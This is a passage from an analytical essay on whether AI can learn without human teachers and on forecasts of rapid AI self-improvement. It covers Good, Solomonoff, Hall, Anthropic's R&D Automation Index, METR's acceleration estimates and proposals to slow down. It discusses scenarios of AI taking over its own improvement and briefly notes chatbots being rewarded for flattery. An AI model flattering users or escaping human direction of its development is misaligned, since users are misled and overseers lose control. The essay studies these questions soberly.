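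Speech seems to combine both kinds of learning. In *Social Feedback to Infants' Babbling Facilitates Rapid Phonological Learning*, Goldstein and Schwade (2008) asked some mothers to respond whenever their nine-month-olds babbled. Those babies soon began to use the sound patterns in their mothers' replies, but babies who heard similar speech at times unrelated to their babbling did not. The mothers' speech supplied an example, but it helped only when it came in response to the baby's own attempts.

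Older children copy even when they have no obvious reason to. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching*, showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so that the steps could be seen to be useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them and the children mostly copied them. Copying everything wastes effort with a puzzle box, but it could save the life of someone learning to prepare food that is poisonous unless treated correctly.

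So Sutton is mostly right about how learning begins, and Patel is right about how people acquire knowledge that took generations to build. Patel's point matters more here because science is that kind of knowledge.

Sutton suggests passing on knowledge by copying the learner instead. He told Patel that this would be "much more important than trying to learn from people". He also warned that a mind that absorbs what a distant copy has learned might take in something that changes or destroys it.

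In a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said prior knowledge was fine and should work together with learning. But he expected developers would eventually stop training robots on internet data, because they could copy an experienced robot and let the copies keep learning.

A second robot could skip childhood by copying the first, but the first would still need a way to learn what people know. Without human text or teachers, it would have to rediscover chemistry, medicine and seal hunting by trial and error, and many of its mistakes would be expensive or dangerous. Human knowledge may one day hold machines back, but until then it lets them skip an enormous number of experiments.

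### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company he founded to attempt this kind of learning. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. The company's agents would adapt over months or years, using internal simulations to predict the results of their actions.

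In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin call the planned system a superlearner. It would have no pretraining and would discover everything, from basic movements to major intellectual advances, through its own experience. Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia, which invested in the company, so they have an interest in making the plan sound promising.

Silver's main argument is that human data will run out. He told *Wired* that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, and that learning from experience is like a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. The comparison supports moving beyond human data, but it also supports starting with it, since people used fossil fuels to build the first wind turbines.

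Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed round in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Sovereign AI, a British government investment programme, also backed it. Three of the people Ineffable hired in September had worked on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how hard it can be to start without human examples.

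Ineffable doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Its funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works. The company's hardest problem may be finding a source of feedback for science that serves the same purpose as the rules in Go.

### Where feedback can replace teachers

A machine can do without teachers if it gets plenty of accurate feedback and succeeds often enough to learn from it. Mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions outside games. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the last, and it can check attempts continuously. Sutton accepts that a model can have the real goal of finding a proof, but he regards this as very different from learning how the physical world behaves. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned with such a checker and reached medal standard on problems from the 2024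 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it practised largely on problems that a language model had translated from human mathematics. A checker can show that a theorem is true, but not whether it is worth proving.

Laboratory science also provides real feedback, but much more slowly. A laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day would take over 13 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Its results would also contain errors, so a failed experiment could mean that the idea was wrong or that someone contaminated the sample.

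Better simulators would help. The podcast's host pointed out to Sutton and Javed that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation. Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators against the real world. He would rather have the machine build its own simulator and correct it from experience. Even then, the machine could correct its simulator only as fast as real-world evidence arrived.

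Sutton thinks a value function can bridge long delays between actions and their results. He gave Patel the example of a founder who may wait ten years for a company to pay off but can tell along the way that success has become more likely. AlphaGo Zero's estimate of who will win, *v*, does the same job in Go. But AlphaGo Zero learned that estimate from millions of finished games, and no founder has seen even a hundred of their own companies through to an outcome. People can judge such a project early partly because they have heard how other people's projects turned out, which is a form of human teaching.

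Social skills are even harder to learn without human teachers. A chatbot can practise negotiating against copies of itself, but it will learn what persuades the copies, not necessarily people. Sutton similarly argues that artificial training data can't reveal what is going on in another person's mind. A popular chatbot gets plenty of feedback from its users, but much of it is inaccurate. People may approve of flattery, and someone who asks for advice about a marriage may not know for years whether it was good. Accurate feedback would have to come from people who had lived with the results, so the machine would still be learning from human teachers.

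## Forecasts of rapid self-improvement

Forecasts of rapid self-improvement apply the argument about skipping childhood to AI research. If an AI system helps to build a better one, the new system starts from everything the old one achieved and can help to build an even better one. The new system may inherit the old one's weights, but more often it inherits code, training data and records of what worked, as OpenAI's Rerun did from OpenAI Five.

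### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. I. J. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Some quotations leave out that condition.

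Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, a forecast that SuperintelligenceRecord lists among failed predictions. Most of the paper is about how a machine could recall information and represent meaning. The famous passage is three sentences long and leaves out two things the conclusion depends on.

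Forecasts of rapid self-improvement depend partly on how much better each new machine would be. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

Good compared the machine with a single person, but large groups of people design machines. A machine could be better than any one engineer and still contribute less than the whole group that built it. Copying the machine could make up the difference, and that idea is central to the next important forecast.

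### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who devised the ideal method of prediction known as Solomonoff induction, tried to estimate in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) when machines would overtake the people who study them. He thought the first step, a general theory of problem solving, would most likely take another 2 to 25 years. Within five or ten years of that, he expected machines that could usefully work on improving themselves and learn from almost any English text. A few years later, he expected a machine to match a person at solving problems in fields such as mathematics and science.

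Solomonoff thought the first such machine would be very expensive to train, but the next would cost very little because its owner could copy the first one's memory into it. He stated this, the first premise of the argument from skipped childhoods, almost four decades before Hinton's lecture on immortal models. He thought it would take not much more than ten years to build ten thousand duplicates, which together would roughly match all the world's computer scientists.

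He then used two equations to describe what would happen next:

*dc/dt* = *Rx*

*d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the research community, including machines, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years.

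Together the equations give *dc/dt* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinitely large in a finite time. This takes 4.62 years if *R* is 1, 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21.51 years if *R* is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore increases the time needed by a factor of less than five.

Solomonoff didn't expect a literal infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid at some point, but he still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold. He estimated that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year on them gives an *R* of 0.1, which puts the infinity point in about 2036.

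In an afterthought, he made two corrections with opposite effects. A human-equivalent machine might cost 3 to 10 times as much as he had assumed. But one large machine might do much more than many separate researchers, because its parts could share everything they know, while scientists can share only what they can put into words. Hinton later made a similar point about copies of a model that share their weights.

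The most important assumption is in the second equation, which implies that a given amount of research always cuts the cost of computing by the same proportion, however many cuts have come before. Solomonoff recognised that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

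### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

By 2007 many AI researchers thought unlimited self-improvement was impossible. They called the idea the bootstrap fallacy, because half a century of attempts had produced programs that improved for a while and then stopped. Hall examined the case for and against the idea in the same paper that covers inductive bias.

People most often mentioned Douglas Lenat's programs AM, which searched for interesting mathematical ideas, and Eurisko, which also searched for better rules of thumb to guide its own searches. Hall thought these came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but both stopped making progress. Solomonoff had noted that Eurisko succeeded in several fields but failed to find good rules for improving itself. More broadly, Hall observed that programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area their designers had chosen,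 and that more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

Animals seem to support the sceptics. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but chimpanzees will never build a machine as intelligent as themselves. People learn much more, but they do it in phases, such as the one in which children acquire language, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. On this argument, no known creature improves itself without limit, so anyone who thinks a machine could has to explain how.

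Hall distinguished unlimited improvement from the lesser achievements of building an equal and running faster. If people built an AI as intelligent as themselves, it could presumably build another, but the series might continue forever without any improvement. Hall also expected ten years of hardware improvements to make the same software run 1,000 times as fast, a gain that Solomonoff had expected to take 40 years. A human-level AI could then read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's work in a couple of weeks, but it might still be unable to learn some things at all.

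Hall answered the sceptics partly by arguing that nature has overcome similar obstacles. Living cells can reproduce themselves, which no factory can do. Evolution, like AM, searches for improvements and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall inferred that something keeps the search manageable as life becomes more complex, and that programmers might be able to use it.

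He also thought that modern humans must have a general learning ability that chimpanzees and Neanderthals lacked. He noted that Neanderthal technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years. But the cause of the human advance is still unknown.

Hall answered the argument from inductive bias with the example he found most convincing, the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memories, age and die, but the community goes on learning.

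He concluded that unlimited improvement is possible, but only for a community of machines each about as able as a research scientist. He suggested that this might require an IQ of about 140, and that a sped-up machine with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done. Any takeoff would therefore come more slowly than writers such as Vernor Vinge and Bostrom had feared. Even with a complete theory of the mind, engineers would need years to turn it into software, and the early versions would be full of bugs.

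Some of Hall's reasons for expecting a delay no longer hold:

- He thought that only the ten or so most powerful supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that each could run about one. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* These agents don't match human researchers in every respect, but hardware no longer limits a company to a single machine.
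- He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was so poorly developed. It is now one of AI's strongest fields, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports.
- He counted the years that people take to grow up, and another decade to become expert, as a reason to expect slow progress. Solomonoff had already explained why this needn't apply to a machine's copies.

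Hall's main condition is harder to judge. Anthropic's agents are numerous enough to form a community, but copies of one model may lack the variety a community needs. In a later post for the Foresight Institute, Hall predicted that individual machines would be narrow, because people would pay for machines that learned specific things quickly and reliably. He expected organisations of these machines to be the general learners, and he called the lone AI that improves itself and takes over the world mostly a myth. Companies have since found many customers for general models, though his point about organisations may still be right.

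### When improvement speeds up

Suppose AI systems do all AI research and take 12 months to double their research ability. They can then work twice as fast. If each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, the next will take less than 12 months, and later ones will be faster still. If each takes more than twice as much work, the doublings will get slower.

Faster thinking doesn't speed up every part of research. An experiment may have to wait for processors or a human volunteer, for example. The last column of this table assumes that such waiting accounts for 10% of the work and takes just as long no matter how capable the systems become.

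| Doubling | Months if work grows 1.5 times | Months if work grows 3 times | Months if work grows 1.5 times and 10% can't speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9 | 18 | 9.9 |
| 3rd | 6.8 | 27 | 8.8 |
| 4th | 5.1 | 41 | 8.6 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 61 | 9.5 |
| 6th | 2.8 | 91 | 11.7 |
| 7th | 2.1 | 137 | 15.6 |
| 8th | 1.6 | 205 | 21.9 |

If each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the last and a fraction *p* of the work can't be sped up, then after *n* doublings, the next one takes 12 × *kⁿ* × (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2*ⁿ*) months. In the first case, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 48 months, so this model must also break down at some point. In the second, progress never stops, but the eighth doubling takes 17 years.

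The third case looks like the first for a while. Improvement speeds up until the fourth doubling, then slows, and by the eighth the 10% that couldn't speed up takes more than 90% of the time. A few years of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration would continue.

Solomonoff's equations have the same threshold. To make each doubling of *x* take *k* times as much research as the last, we can divide the right side of his second equation by *x*^β, where *k* = 2^β. For large *x*, *dx/dt* is then roughly proportional to *x*^((3 − β)/2). *x* reaches infinity in finite time only if that exponent is greater than 1, which requires *k* to be less than 2. If *k* is exactly 2, growth is exponential. Hall described science as improving itself exponentially, which would put it at the threshold, and even that took a growing number of scientists.

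Inherited knowledge lets each doubling start where the last one ended, but how much work the next one takes depends on several possible bottlenecks.

Researchers have to test ideas about training by training models, and a full test may take as long as training a new model. If that takes two months, a new generation can't appear every month, however quickly AI systems write the code. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, which would reduce the share of work that can't be sped up.

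AI systems need processors both to operate and to run experiments. A more efficient algorithm gets more from existing processors, but building a new chip factory takes years.

Some improvements depend on data that doesn't exist yet. A model can practise programming all day, but data on how patients do five years after a new treatment takes five years to collect.

People can be a bottleneck too. The Next Web reports that Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go.

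### Measurements inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

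Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company is publishing such figures because outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies.

The rise is steep, but Anthropic compiled the figures from its own Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

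Even with an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work, we wouldn't know how much faster the company was going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time.

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, tried to measure the speed directly. Its researchers spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the best public evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

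METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

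Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly measure tasks with clear answers, where progress may be easier. METR also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

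Employees gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. For example, if AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company would go only 1.85 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, and said the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do the whole job by itself.

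Anthropic's own estimates were also rising. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card (the document that describes a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks those models matter a great deal, because from the public models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace.

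Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own. His reason is plausible, but as he acknowledged, Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy.

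In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. Ajeya Cotra, who produced the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

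AI has probably sped up AI research at one leading company, but the evidence can't show whether feedback is above the threshold, because the first and third cases in the table look alike early on. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data to continued progress over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in that conclusion. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers rather than working on its own, so human speed still limited the process.

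### What divides fast and slow forecasts

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. He judges that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research speeds itself up rapidly, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Some people who follow the field closely had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

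Anthropic described three possible futures earlier in the year, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because of shortages of energy or chips, but the company thought this unlikely because it saw no sign of a slowdown. In the second, where Anthropic placed itself, AI keeps making research more efficient while people decide the direction of the research, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI fully takes over its own improvement.

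*Limits to Learning* argues that progress would be slower because data limits any intelligence, human or artificial. On this account, people do clever things mainly by imitating ideas that earlier people discovered through trial and error. Even simple ideas are hard to find; Einstein, for example, never thought of putting wheels on his suitcase. The essay attributes AlphaGo Zero's rapid improvement to the almost unlimited data from self-play. Outside such games, a machine would have to test its ideas in the world and would usually fail before it succeeded.

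The essay is right that intelligence can't replace all observation. But it also argues that groups gather experience much more effectively than individuals, which favours machines that can run as thousands of copies. AI research also depends less on slow data from the outside world, since a researcher who changes how a small model trains can find out within hours whether its errors fell.

Research on human expertise helps to explain where the two views differ. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala explains that practice builds expertise only with good feedback. He cites a review by Shanteau which found that experts perform well in fields such as chess, weather forecasting and mathematics, where feedback tends to be quick and tasks repeat. Parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists were among those who performed badly. Sotala thinks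 unpredictable surroundings limit what any intelligence can do, but he sees no reason to assume people are already close to that limit, and he doesn't rule out a rapid rise in AI's abilities.

Some parts of AI research give quick feedback, as chess does, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Other parts are more like a parole officer's work, and a researcher may need months or years to learn whether a new model gives good advice or an unusual research direction was worthwhile. The fast forecasts assume that progress on quickly tested work will either be enough or carry over to the rest, while the slow ones assume that the rest will soon limit overall progress. METR's estimate is based mostly on tasks with clear answers, where the fast view is most likely to be right, so it doesn't settle this disagreement.

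*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on the information companies choose to release, and that existing benchmarks aren't sufficient to forecast the path of automated research.

### Choosing to go slower

All these forecasts concern how fast AI could improve if developers kept going, but developers or governments could decide to slow down. In the fast case in the table, a six-month pause before the eighth doubling would lengthen it from 1.6 months to 7.6. The same pause before the first doubling would lengthen it by only half, from 12 months to 18. A pause wouldn't change the feedback itself, however, so the earlier pace could return when the pause ended.

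On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR was already working inside the company, and its estimate for October was still twice the earlier pace. Anthropic said it would expect its automation figures to change if companies coordinated to slow down.

According to The Next Web, the company argues that a pause by one developer would mainly change which developer leads. It wants a system in which several leading developers, in more than one country, could slow or stop together and verify that the others had done so.
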